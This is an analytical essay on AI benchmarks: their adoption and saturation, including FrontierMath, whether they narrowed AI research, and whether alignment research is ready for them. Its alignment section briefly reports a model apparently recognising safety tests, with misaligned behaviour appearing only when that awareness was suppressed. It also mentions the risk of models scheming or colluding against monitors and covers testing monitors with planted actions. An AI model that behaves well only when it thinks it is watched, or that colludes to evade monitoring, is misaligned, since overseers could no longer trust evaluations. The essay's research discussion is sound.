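All these cases concern tests that somebody adopted, and most theories of benchmarking are based on such tests. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers a wider range, with 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from Papers With Code, a public database of results. Only 1,935 of them, or 51 per cent, had results from three or more different times. The rest appeared once or twice, with no later results in the database.

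That share could be too high or too low. Ott and colleagues checked the database against a sample of 365 papers and estimated that it held about a third of all record-setting results, so some of the apparently abandoned benchmarks were probably in use. But the count also left out any benchmark for which nobody ever reported a result. Use was concentrated in a minority of benchmarks. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22 per cent accounted for as many papers as all the others together.

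Ott and colleagues compared 20 heavily used datasets with 20 little-used ones to find out how they differed. All 40 had their first results in 2018, so neither group had had more time to catch on.

| | 20 heavily used datasets | 20 little-used datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of papers reporting results | 14 | 2 |
| Median number of different tasks | 2 | 1 |
| Makers advertised a leaderboard | 35% | 0% |
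| First or last author at a leading company or university | 50% | 20% |
| Median number of institutions among the makers | 2 | 1 |
| Makers proposed it as part of a competition | 10% | 15% |

The differences in the last two rows could easily be chance. Sim's theory suggests that broad participation in making a benchmark helps it spread, so one might expect more institutions behind the popular datasets. But the number of institutions is a poor measure of participation, because a community can discuss a test at workshops without its members becoming authors. The row on leading companies and universities fits a different explanation, that researchers notice what well-known places produce, though those places may also make better datasets.

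Holding a competition made no visible difference, although DARPA and ImageNet both held them. The comparison is weak evidence, with only two datasets in one group and three in the other, but it suggests that a contest alone is not enough. DARPA's speech contests also came with grants, and ImageNet ran its contest jointly with one that vision researchers already knew.

Nobody recorded how far the likely users of these 40 datasets agreed about the task before 2018, which we would need to know to tell whether agreement came before the benchmarks or after them. An ignored benchmark may have arrived in a community that was not ready for it, or it may have been dull, difficult to run or unknown.

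### How long a benchmark has to last

If a benchmark helps people to agree, they presumably need some time to use it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how long tests of language models stay informative. They chose 60 benchmarks, largely ones that appeared repeatedly in developers' reports or that many papers cited, and compared the five best scores on each. Their index is

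*S = exp(−R²)*, where *R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE*

Here *s₁* is the best score, *s₅* the fifth best and *SE* an estimate of how much the difference between them could vary by chance. When the scores are close together, *R* is near 0 and *S* near 1. Akhtar and colleagues called a benchmark highly saturated if *S* was at least 0.7, and 29 of the 60 were.

The exact number of saturated benchmarks depends on a choice in the formula. Suppose a test has 1,600 questions and the two scores are 92 and 90 per cent. The usual estimate of chance variation would use all 1,600 questions and give an *S* of about 0.02, meaning the test still separates the models. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions, here 40, so that a few huge test sets would not dominate the results. That gives an *S* of about 0.91, which is very high saturation. When they repeated the analysis with the usual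 estimate, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18 per cent kept their category. Their study is therefore better evidence for how benchmarks rank by saturation than for how many are saturated.

About 43 per cent of the benchmarks less than two years old were highly saturated, compared with 55 per cent of those older than five years, a difference that could be due to chance. Because Akhtar and colleagues selected benchmarks that people were still using, their figures are almost no guide to tests that nobody took up. They do show that researchers and companies can keep reporting scores on a shared benchmark after those scores have stopped separating the best models.

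FrontierMath Tier 4 had one of the shortest useful lives. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, launched it in July 2025 as a set of 50 very hard mathematics problems, most of them written by professors and postdoctoral researchers. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026), each author typically did several weeks of research and then turned the result into a problem with an answer that a computer could check. At launch, the best model scored about 5 per cent, and Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of the sample problems for decades.

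Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 reached saturation in fourteen months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private problems, or 13 per cent, in a standard run. By the time of Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, at least one model had solved 20 of the 48. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and solved the last problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch declared the test saturated. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also wrote that the model "saturates FrontierMath Tier 4".

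The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a revision in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven, which left 43. In November 2025 it had also let models use ten times as much text, because more and more of them were running out, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Some of the rise therefore reflects a fairer test, but an increase from about 5 to almost 98 per cent is far too large for these revisions alone to explain.

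A researcher has about enough time in fourteen months to hear of a test, write a paper and present it at one annual conference. If the ImageNet contest had saturated that fast after its start in 2010, it would have ended before anybody entered a neural network. FrontierMath's history makes it doubtful that AI benchmarks will always last the many years that Sim thought a consensus needs.

FrontierMath is nevertheless a poor test of whether a short-lived benchmark can unite people, because mathematicians already agreed on what makes an answer correct. Some of the benchmark's answers were still wrong. It was also hard for outsiders to adopt because Epoch keeps nearly all the problems private, so a student could not run it every hour, as the speech researchers ran theirs. OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath, had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4.

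A series of benchmarks may last longer than any single test in it. The groups around TREC and SPEC kept meeting for the same general purpose while their tests changed. FrontierMath already has successors. In one, *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody has to write an answer key. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the others solved none. A community could form around such a series even if each test lasted only a year, provided that the organisers, the rules and the reasons for taking part stayed much the same. A year per test would probably be too short where people still have to work out what they want to measure.

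### What would decide the matter

The most useful evidence would come from comparing pairs of benchmarks released in the same year for similar tasks, where one became standard and the other did not. For each pair, researchers would need to know how far the intended users agreed beforehand, who proposed the benchmark, what it cost to run and whether a sponsor rewarded its use. The people judging the earlier agreement should not know which benchmark succeeded, because it is easy to find signs of readiness in a field that later flourished.

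If Sim is right, then among tests with similar funding, the successful ones should mostly come from communities that agreed more at the start. If a benchmark can create the agreement, tests with a strong sponsor should succeed about as often in divided communities as in united ones, and a few years later their users should agree more than the users of failed tests do. Both could be true, since people might need to share an idea of the task beforehand and come to share methods afterwards, as in the speech and ImageNet cases.

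It is too late to survey the researchers of 1987, but their papers are still available. A manageable first study could compare definitions of question answering in papers from before and after SQuAD's release in 2016, to see whether they became more alike. Definitions from researchers who never worked with SQuAD would serve as a comparison. If those changed just as much, the benchmark was probably following a change already under way.

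## Whether benchmarks caused AI research to narrow

Researchers can partly check the claim that AI research became a monoculture by counting, and they have counted methods, datasets and topics. A field can narrow in one of these without narrowing in another. For example, it can apply one method to more and more topics, or test many methods on one dataset.

The counts show that AI research narrowed in some respects, but they are much weaker evidence about why. Fast processors, large datasets and corporate funding changed the field at about the same time, and most of the counts cover only researchers who already used benchmarks.

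### Methods

Koch and Peterson collected 90,000 papers published at 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018. They searched titles, abstracts and topic labels for keywords belonging to five approaches, including neural networks, support vector machines and Bayesian models. Because yearly counts fluctuate by chance, they used a statistical method to estimate the underlying rate at which papers on each approach appeared, and to find when that rate changed by more than chance would explain. The rate for neural networks rose sharply in 2013, the year after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, while the rates for the other approaches stayed roughly flat.

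Koch and Peterson treat a flat publication rate as a decline because the field was growing exponentially. Suppose 200 of a field's 2,000 papers each year are about support vector machines, a share of 10 per cent. If the field grows to 8,000 papers a year and the 200 stay the same, the share falls to 2.5 per cent, although as many people may be studying the method as before. A flat rate could therefore mean that hardly anyone left the older methods and nearly all the newcomers chose deep learning. This matters for the worry about lost ideas, because a few researchers may be enough to preserve an idea.

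The five approaches also differ in breadth. "Neural networks" covers many designs, and Koch and Peterson describe considerable experimentation with new ones between 2012 and 2017. They see almost no major innovation in design from then until 2021, but their keyword counts can't be used to confirm this because they don't distinguish one neural network design from another.

A more serious limit for the argument about benchmarks is that the counts start in 1993, six years after DARPA's first speech contest, so they do not show how varied AI's methods were before benchmarks arrived. They show that benchmarks and a variety of methods coexisted for about twenty years before a sudden change.

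### The researchers who were already there

Finding out whether researchers changed their methods or were outnumbered by newcomers requires following individuals. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li tracked 5,359 people who published at least one paper at ICML or NeurIPS between 2003 and 2012. For each year up to 2022, they compared the titles and abstracts of each person's new papers with those of their earlier papers, scoring the similarity from 0 to 100. A high score means the person continued much the same work.

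Most researchers partly changed direction. After 2012, about 60 per cent of the yearly scores for similarity to earlier work fell between 25 and 50. The most prolific researchers and members of large, long-standing teams changed least. After 2012, a similarity score ten points higher was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year, but also with papers that ranked 1.8 percentile points lower in citations among those from the same conference and year. This citation gap was close to zero until 2015 and then grew.

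Bao, Lu and Li checked whether persistent researchers were simply working on topics that had gone out of fashion. Comparing papers only with others on the same topic removed about a fifth of the penalty. They also matched 926 pairs of researchers with similar records before 2013. In each pair, one researcher later changed more than the other. The persistent researchers' papers ranked about one percentile point lower, a difference that could easily be chance.

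The number of group members publishing at the two conferences also fell, from 1,398 in 2012 to 791 in 2013 and 588 in 2015. Some of this fall would have happened anyway. Bao, Lu and Li chose people who had published by 2012, so anyone whose only paper appeared that year counts in 2012 and drops out in 2013. A group chosen in the same way for an earlier decade would show how large a fall is normal. Those who left were mostly people with few papers, few citations and short careers. People who had kept closely to their earlier work were not clearly more or less likely to leave, so there is little sign that deep learning drove out specialists in older methods in particular.

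None of this measures the effect of benchmarks. Researchers who persisted might have lost citations because their methods scored badly, or because colleagues found deep learning more useful for reasons unrelated to benchmark scores.

### Datasets

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, came closer to measuring benchmark use itself. They took their data from Papers With Code, the public database that Ott and colleagues later used to study saturation. They defined 133 "task communities", each consisting of the papers on one task, such as sentiment analysis, and found which datasets the papers used. They then calculated each community's Gini coefficient, a measure that economists use for income inequality. If a community has *n* datasets and its papers use dataset *i* a total of *xᵢ* times, the coefficient is

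*G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2(n − 1) Σᵢ xᵢ)*

The Gini coefficient of dataset use is 0 if a community's papers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they use only one. By 2020 the median across communities was 0.60, the value for a community that used four datasets 24, 10, 4 and 2 times. After allowing for the size and age of each community, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020.

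They also found that communities often borrowed their datasets from other tasks:

| Median across communities | All tasks | Computer vision | General methods | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of papers using a dataset made for another task | 57.8% | 71.9% | 74.1% | 27.4% |
| Share of datasets made for the community's own task | 62.5% | 53.3% | 52.6% | 76.0% |

Most communities made more datasets than they imported, but their papers mainly used the imported ones. Only about 7.5 per cent of image-generation papers tested their programs on a dataset made for that purpose. Researchers at twelve institutions introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of all uses in the database. Koch said in AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022) that most of these institutions owed their position to one or two datasets each. He suggested a social reason for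 this, that a researcher may know of a more suitable dataset but choose a famous one because reviewers will recognise it.

Language research was an exception. Its communities made more of their own datasets and borrowed far fewer. Concentration also grew more slowly there, but that difference was no longer statistically significant when Koch and colleagues included smaller communities, 269 in all. The difference in borrowing remained. To explain the exception, they suggest that language communities may be larger and more coherent, or that text may be easier to collect and label, but they leave the question open.

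Language research complicates the view that concentrating on a few benchmarks leads a field to concentrate on one method. Language researchers had a wider supply of datasets, yet they adopted the transformer as thoroughly as anyone. A field can evidently have many benchmarks and still settle on one approach, perhaps because the same approach performs best on most of them.

Part of the rise in concentration could come from changes in the database's coverage. Papers With Code covered 39 per cent of the papers that ten leading conferences published in 2015, and 69 per cent of those from 2020. The missing papers mostly had few citations, so they are less likely to have used a popular new dataset, but the papers covered in 2015 may differ from those covered in 2020. Concentration itself is easier to confirm than its rise. *DataFinder* (2023), which describes a system for recommending datasets,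 reports that in every field it covered, more than half of the papers using public data used at least one of the five most popular datasets. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a collection of recordings made from a car. These figures are approximate because they rest on automatic labels.

In the interview with AIhub, Koch said that the 2021 results show a risk of distorted progress and wasted money, but that the study had not examined whether either was happening.

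### Topics

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, measured the diversity of topics in AI papers. They picked out the AI papers from 1.84 million in a public archive of preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review. A program then grouped words that tended to occur together into 750 topics. They discarded 193 of these as too general and applied three measures of diversity to the rest.

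One measure considers only how evenly papers spread over topics. Another also counts how different the topics are:

*D = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of topic *i*, and *dᵢⱼ* is the distance between two topics, which is large if they seldom appear in the same paper. If a field divides its papers equally between two topics at a distance of 0.8, *D* is 0.40. If 90 per cent of the papers are on one topic, *D* falls to about 0.14. The third measure does not depend on shares, so a field keeps its score as long as somebody still works on the unusual topics.

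On the first two measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in about 2017. The third rose earlier and more smoothly, then mostly levelled off. Klinger and colleagues describe this as broadly consistent with narrowing, because diversity had stagnated and perhaps begun to fall by 2020. But AI papers covered an increasingly wide range of subjects during the first five years of deep learning's rise, when the other methods Koch and Peterson describe were losing ground. The most likely explanation is that people applied one method to many new problems. The diversity of academic fields represented in published AI research is a separate measure, and it has declined, according to MIT Media Lab's summary of research by Morgan Frank and others.

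Klinger and colleagues also compared papers that had at least one author from a company with papers that had none. In equal samples of 1,000 papers from after 2015, the company papers were less diverse on every measure. They were more often about language, vision, advertising and computing hardware, and less often about health and ethics. They received about twice as many citations on average, 26.5 against 13.6.

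The evidence was weaker when Klinger and colleagues compared 188 individual organisations, adjusting for how much each published. Companies were narrower in 15 of the 18 estimates, but the difference was more than twice its standard error in only five. Stanford, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft. These universities work closely with companies, which may explain their narrowness, but Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and do not claim to show the cause.

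### Rival causes

Benchmarks alone cannot explain a change that began in 2013, and Koch and Peterson do not claim otherwise. In their account, deep learning took over when faster processors and larger datasets let it outperform other methods. Their account leaves open whether deep learning would have taken over as completely if researchers had judged it by several standards instead of one.

The arrival of graphics processors fits the timing of the narrowing better than benchmarks do. In 2007 Andrew Ng and his students showed that these chips could greatly speed up the training of neural networks. Other methods gained much less from them. Klinger and colleagues mention Sara Hooker's term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea succeeds partly because the available machines happen to suit it. The counts support the view that new hardware started the narrowing, because methods stayed varied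 through two decades of benchmarks and narrowed a few years after the processors became usable. The counts do not show whether benchmarks then added to it.

Large datasets are harder to separate from benchmarks because they were sometimes the same thing. ImageNet supplied both the pictures AlexNet learned from and the contest it won. If somebody had released the pictures without a contest, neural networks might have improved just as much, but people might have taken longer to notice. The two causes are easier to tell apart in language research. From 2013, researchers increasingly trained networks to predict missing or following words in ordinary text, then tested them on separate benchmarks. A study could therefore compare the growth of training text with the use of benchmarks, but none of these studies does.

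There is also some evidence that company money contributed to the narrowing. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reports that many talented people moved from universities to companies over the past decade, with young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions the most likely to go. Their later work tended to be less novel and to have less impact. Some of this decline may be a return to normal, since people whom companies hire at the height of their success often do less well afterwards. It is also unclear whether the money caused the narrowing or followed it. Google founded its deep learning group in 2011, before AlexNet, but much of the investment came after deep learning had begun to succeed, so the money may have reinforced the narrowing more than it started it.

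The simplest rival explanation is that deep learning works better. It is also the hardest to test with these data, because "better" usually means a higher benchmark score. Still, a method that did well only on benchmarks should have spread less in fields that rarely used them.

Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) provide some evidence on this in *From inference to prediction*. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers published from 1990 to 2025 for the names of 255 techniques, and found 4.9 million papers that mentioned at least one. They classed some techniques, such as linear regression, as tools for inference, which researchers use to understand how variables are related, and others, such as neural networks, as tools for prediction. In health and the social sciences, which have traditionally valued interpretable methods, tools for prediction are displacing tools for inference.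 This happened first with deep learning between 2015 and 2021, and again after 2022 as researchers came to rely on commercial models.

Health researchers do not usually need a leaderboard score to publish, which suggests that deep learning attracted them for reasons besides its benchmark results. However, the methods they adopted had already won AI contests, and that may be partly why they chose them. The counts may also overstate the change, since authors are probably more likely to name a new neural network in an abstract than a familiar regression. Méndez Isla and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Hao and colleagues, which found that AI in the natural sciences increases individual researchers' influence but narrows their topics towards areas with plenty of data. That points to data rather than benchmarks as the cause.

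### A design that could tell them apart

Subfields of AI adopted benchmarks at different dates, which makes it possible to separate their effect from causes that affected every subfield at once. Speech recognition began using them in 1987, and parts of language research followed in the 1990s. For each subfield and year, researchers could measure how concentrated methods were by summing the squares of each method's share of papers. The sum is 0.25 for four methods with equal shares and 0.73 when one method has 85 per cent and three have 5 per cent each.

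Suppose two subfields both stood at 0.25 in 2010. By 2016 one that relied on benchmarks had reached 0.73, and one that did not had reached 0.45. The second subfield's rise of 0.20 is an estimate of what processors and the general excitement about deep learning would have done anyway. The remaining 0.28 is an estimate of what benchmarks added. With many subfields and years, the same comparison becomes a regression:

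*Cₛₜ = aₛ + bₜ + βBₛₜ + γ(Bₛₜ × Gₜ) + error*

*Cₛₜ* is the concentration of methods in subfield *s* in year *t*, and *Bₛₜ* is how far the subfield relied on benchmarks, for instance the share of its papers that reported a score on a shared dataset. *Gₜ* is the computing power a typical laboratory could afford. *aₛ* covers lasting differences between subfields, and *bₜ* covers anything that affected all of them equally in a given year. If benchmarks narrow research on their own, *β* should be positive. On Koch and Peterson's account, benchmarks narrow a field only once some method can turn extra computing into better scores, so *β* should be close to zero and *γ* positive. If processors alone were responsible, and helped every subfield about equally, both should be close to zero.

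The main difficulty is that subfields did not adopt benchmarks at random. A task with clear right answers is easy to score and may also suit deep learning, so benchmarks and deep learning could appear together even if neither caused the other. Subfields whose funder imposed a benchmark would make a better comparison than those that chose one, though DARPA also preferred tasks it could score. A study would also need to check whether early and late adopters were already diverging before the benchmarks arrived. Bao, Lu and Li did a similar check on persistent and flexible researchers and found no sign of different trends before 2013. Company money would have to be measured separately for each subfield, for example by the share of papers with a company author.

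Benchmarks can also influence researchers in other subfields. If a theorist takes up neural networks after reading about ImageNet, a comparison between subfields would understate the effect of benchmarks.

Contest organisers could test the role of computing more directly by running the same task in two divisions, one open and one with strict limits on computing power and training data. If entrants in the limited division used a wider range of methods, that would suggest that a shared score narrows research mainly when people can improve their score by spending more on computing and data. The organisers would have to offer equal prizes and publicity for both divisions, or the strongest teams would all enter the open one.

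An easier first study could build on the data and code that Koch and colleagues released. Researchers would label the methods used in each paper, then check whether the communities that concentrated most on a few datasets in 2015 had lost the most variety in their methods by 2020. Nearly all these communities used benchmarks, so the study could compare degrees of reliance but could not show what happens without benchmarks. It would at least test whether concentration on a few datasets is linked to less variety in methods, which the example of language research makes doubtful.

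## Whether alignment research is ready for shared benchmarks

The entrants in DARPA's speech contests could all tell whether a program had got the words right. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend, may not agree even on what counts as success. Many of them call their field pre-paradigmatic, Kuhn's description of fields whose schools share no basic problems, methods or standards of success. If they are right, Sim's theory implies that they should wait before building benchmarks. Koch and Peterson's history is less discouraging, because AI was itself a protoscience when benchmarks organised it.

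### What people mean by "pre-paradigmatic"

Eleni Angelou, who works in the philosophy of science, calls AI safety pre-paradigmatic in *There is no royal road to alignment*. Angelou had hoped that philosophy might speed the field up, but concluded that nothing replaces building models and testing them. When the post was written, in the time of GPT-3, one difficulty was that researchers could not yet observe the technology they were trying to make safe. That difficulty has shrunk, since they can now run experiments on very capable systems. The case for calling the field pre-paradigmatic therefore depends more on how much researchers disagree.

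Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of agents, gives a more specific definition in *Pre-paradigmatic*. In a pre-paradigmatic field, researchers broadly agree on a cluster of problems but have no generally agreed concepts, theories or methods. This is milder than Kuhn's picture of early electricity research, in which people could not tell which facts mattered. A benchmark needs agreement on a problem and a score, so a field that is pre-paradigmatic only in Dovetail's sense might be ready for one. But Dovetail adds that many of its own problems consist of finding definitions, and nobody can score progress on a task that has not yet been defined.

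*You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that alignment needs new theoretical paradigms to explain how patterns in training data shape a network's internal structure, and how that structure determines its behaviour in new situations.

Some people in the field think Kuhn is the wrong guide. They argue that physicists can disagree about what an explanation is, but alignment researchers want to produce a particular thing, a powerful AI system that is good for people. Alignment researchers mostly agree on this goal but are confused about how to reach it, so the Apollo programme may be a better model than the history of physics. Angelou sees building general AI as fast as possible as engineering, but making it safe as a science, in which theory usually comes first.

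Researchers also disagree about whether the field should try to adopt a paradigm soon. Opponents argue that the goal of making AIs well-behaved leaves open both what kind of AI to expect and what counts as behaving well. Researchers could unite around an abstraction such as agency and hope that the rest becomes easy once they understand it, but reaching that kind of understanding has taken decades or longer in other sciences. Or they could settle both questions now, without knowing whether they had chosen the right problem. Opponents prefer several paradigms side by side, each with its assumptions stated.

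Building a benchmark resembles fixing both meanings, because its makers have to choose particular AI systems and behaviour. By this argument, several benchmarks with stated assumptions would do little harm, but a single dominant one would be premature. A related complaint in the discussion of *No one size fit all epistemic strategy* is that Kuhn allows a mature science only one paradigm, although many advances depended on pluralism. Kuhn's Postscript partly answers this by allowing a community of fewer than twenty-five people to have its own paradigm.

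### Interpretability and its disputed paradigm

Mechanistic interpretability, which studies a neural network's internal activity and parameters to work out how it produces its outputs, shows how hard the label "pre-paradigmatic" is to apply. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Lee Sharkey argued in 2025 that the subfield has always had a paradigm, which it inherited from computational neuroscience. Both fields assume that networks represent things and that a representation can be spread over many neurons. Neuroscientists have looked since 1959 for the stimulus that most excites a given neuron, and interpretability researchers use the same method on artificial neurons. Both fields also accept similar discoveries as contributions, such as a human neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston (2005) and an artificial one that responded to Donald Trump (2021).

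Sharkey then tells the subfield's history as a series of small paradigms. Researchers first showed that networks contain structure people can understand. But many neurons responded to several unrelated things, which made it hard to say what any one neuron did. A 2022 paper studied a possible reason, that networks store more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers then adopted sparse dictionary learning, which describes a network's activity as a combination of many patterns, only a few of them active at a time. This method had anomalies too, and by 2025 Sharkey thought a new crisis had begun. Sharkey's group was trying to split a network's parameters, instead of its activity, into meaningful parts.

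A reader with a background in neuroscience replied that some of these parallels would hold for almost any science. Switching a part off to see what changes, for instance, is the most basic kind of experiment. Sharkey conceded that the question is partly subjective, and that interpretability could reasonably count as pre-paradigmatic if seen as a branch of machine learning. Sharkey also doubted that the answer should change what anyone does.

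Several readers thought that people who say "pre-paradigmatic" mean only that the subfield has no good paradigm. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* illustrates the problem with people studying an unknown quantity that rises both when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix. They might decide that it stands for two unrelated things because they lack the concept of entropy, which covers both. A benchmark that rewarded explanations for matching each part of a network to one familiar concept would penalise a part that tracked something like entropy, and researchers might never find out that they were missing a concept.

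### Sim's signs of readiness

Sim's prerequisites for benchmarking are maturity, collaboration and a tradition of comparison. Alignment research largely meets the first two. Lotfi and colleagues, who oppose early benchmarks, report that the NeurIPS conference lists safety and interpretability among its topics and has hosted workshops on alignment and interpretability. Alignment and safety papers won awards at NeurIPS in 2023 and 2024, and in 2025 at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. The main AI companies have teams for this work, and several governments have set up AI safety institutes.

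Interpretability researchers collaborate unusually widely. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has contributors from at least twelve organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT. Since they could write a joint list of open problems, they presumably agree to some extent on what the problems are.

| Sign of readiness | Alignment research as a whole | Interpretability |
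|---|---|---|
| Approaches have multiplied | Yes | Yes, including sparse dictionaries, steering and parameter decomposition |
| People recognise a separate area | Yes, at conferences, in companies and in governments | Mostly, though some critics count it as a branch of explainable AI |
| Researchers see themselves as members | Probably | Yes |
| Research networks | Yes | Yes |
| Workshops and meetings | Yes | Yes |
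| Standards for data, files, reports and papers | Little sign of them | Weak, since researchers still use "feature" in several senses |
| Accepted ways to validate results | Disputed | Disputed |
| Comparison in the literature | Uneven | Growing, often against simple methods |
| Common examples | Some | Some |

The answers get worse towards the bottom of the table, where the signs concern comparison, as one would expect of a field that grew quickly and attracted money before settling how to judge its results. Counting the favourable signs would therefore be misleading, because a benchmark depends most directly on the missing ones.

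Interpretability researchers began to disagree openly about validation in late 2025. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the company's interpretability team gave up on fully reverse-engineering networks. The team now picks problems that bear directly on safety and measures progress with proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal. It tries simple techniques first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and develops new methods only if these fail. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists this approach as a separate research agenda.

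Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, drew on a case from Anthropic, where researchers suspected that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised that it was being tested for safety. According to *Balancing rigor and utility*, the model had shown misaligned behaviour in 0 per cent of cases. Researchers found a direction in its internal activity that corresponded to awareness of being evaluated. When they subtracted this direction, a technique known as activation steering, the rate rose to 8 per cent. That figure is more believable than zero, but it may not be the true rate, because the subtraction could have affected the model in other ways.

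This case gives interpretability a common example, which is one of Sim's signs. It also reveals a problem that MNIST's users never had, because a program that reads digits treats a test image like any other. A capable model may behave better when it recognises a test, so researchers cannot determine from the benchmark alone whether a low misalignment score means that the model is well aligned or that it recognised the test.

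*Balancing rigor and utility* supports DeepMind's change of direction but objects that the team has no way to notice when a proxy has stopped tracking its goal. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* is more hostile. It argues that the new rule compares work that looks inside a model with methods that skip that extra effort, so the research that survives will be whatever beat the simple methods, whether or not anyone understood the model better. The two camps share models and many techniques, but they disagree about whether understanding is a result in its own right. A benchmark that scored only successful interventions would favour the pragmatic camp, much as ImageNet's error rate did not measure the explanations reviewers wanted.

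### Honesty and oversight

Honesty and oversight seem less like separate communities than interpretability does. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak treats honesty and the monitoring of models as parts of one research programme, alongside following people's intentions and aligning large groups of AI agents. Sim's questions about who belongs and which meetings they attend are therefore hard to answer for either subject. Sim's questions about performance measures are more useful here, especially the question of whether there are right answers.

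A test of honesty has right answers once researchers decide what they mean by honesty. Suppose a model has learned an outdated name for a capital city and gives it when asked. The answer would fail a test of whether the model's statements are true, but it would pass a test of whether the model says what it believes, if researchers had some way of finding out what it believes. Researchers can settle this without a theory of honesty by giving the two tests different names, but they will have trouble if they report both results as "honesty".

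Oversight researchers study how people, often with the help of other AI systems, can check a capable model's work. They can create tests with known answers, for example by planting 100 forbidden actions in records of a model's work and counting how many a monitor finds. If one monitor finds 70 and another finds 85, with equally few false alarms, nearly everyone would prefer the second, whatever their theory of agency. But planted actions may be easier to find than those a model tries to hide. Barak also warned in March 2026 that using models to monitor other models depends on the absence of serious scheming or collusion, which researchers have to keep checking for.

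Sim thought benchmarks work best for evaluating technology, where engineering questions dominate, and distinguished this know-how from understanding a phenomenon. By that standard, oversight seems the most ready of the three subjects. Interpretability is divided because DeepMind's team wants know-how, while its critics want to understand the phenomenon. Agent foundations, Dovetail's field, is the least ready because its main task is to work out what its terms should mean.

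### The "such-that" argument

Lotfi and colleagues think the difficulty of benchmarking alignment goes deeper than the field's immaturity. AI researchers used to ask whether machines can exhibit intelligent behaviour, but they increasingly ask whether machines can do so while being aligned, interpretable, safe and governable. For the old question, the task fixed the criteria for success. A photograph either contains a bird or does not, and the rules of Go exist before anyone plays. But people have to work out through deliberation what counts as aligned or safe, and their answers vary with context and change over time. Lotfi and colleagues exclude from this argument practical requirements such as speed and energy use, which researchers can measure in the old way.

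Lotfi and colleagues argue that a field that has not agreed on its goal cannot check whether a benchmark tracks that goal. Researchers will still improve their scores, so the benchmark speeds up progress towards "whichever operationalization happens to gain traction first". The researchers it drives out may include those who would have found out what to measure. Lotfi and colleagues add that governments are beginning to write benchmark-style evaluation into their AI rules, and that legal standards are much harder to revise than a community's habits.

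A 2017 result by Chouldechova shows that reasonable standards can conflict. Suppose a program predicts who will fail to repay a loan. In group A, 50 of 100 people will fail to repay, and in group B, 20 of 100. In each group, the program catches 80 per cent of these people, and 80 per cent of those it flags do fail to repay, so it seems to treat the groups alike.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
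| People who will not repay | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, people the program flags | 40 | 16 |
| People who will repay | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, people the program flags by mistake | 10 | 4 |
| Share of reliable people flagged by mistake | 20% | 5% |

A reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be turned away by mistake as one in the other group. When two groups default at different rates, no imperfect program can equalise all three rates. A fairness benchmark therefore has to leave one of them out, and more data will not determine which.

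Safety tests involve similar choices. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test that counted only how often it refused dangerous ones. Test designers therefore have to include harmless requests and decide how many needless refusals to accept to prevent one harm. Lotfi and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who rejects what he calls the "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the technical problem first and add the values later.

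Skeptics of shared benchmarks can also point to the history of backpropagation, the central technique for training neural networks. It first appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis about rounding errors, which did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos applied it to them in a 1974 thesis in the behavioural sciences, and it became popular in machine learning only in 1986. Nobody could have set up a benchmark for it beforehand, because nobody knew it was needed. The example supports protecting varied research in general, but it is weak evidence against benchmarks in particular, since all of this happened before DARPA's contests began.

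Critics reply that safety needs more rigorous measurement, and that training models on human ratings succeeded because people could evaluate the results. Lotfi and colleagues accept that researchers should develop measures, but object to using them to decide which work gets published and funded before anyone has shown that the measures track the real goal.

The two questions differ less sharply than Lotfi and colleagues suggest. Researchers used TREC and the natural language inference benchmarks for years, although the right answers in both rested partly on judgement and convention. Lotfi and colleagues also say that decades of experience justified confidence in capability benchmarks. But DARPA had no such experience in speech in 1987, so a rule of validating benchmarks before competing on them might have prevented the contests that they credit with making progress measurable.

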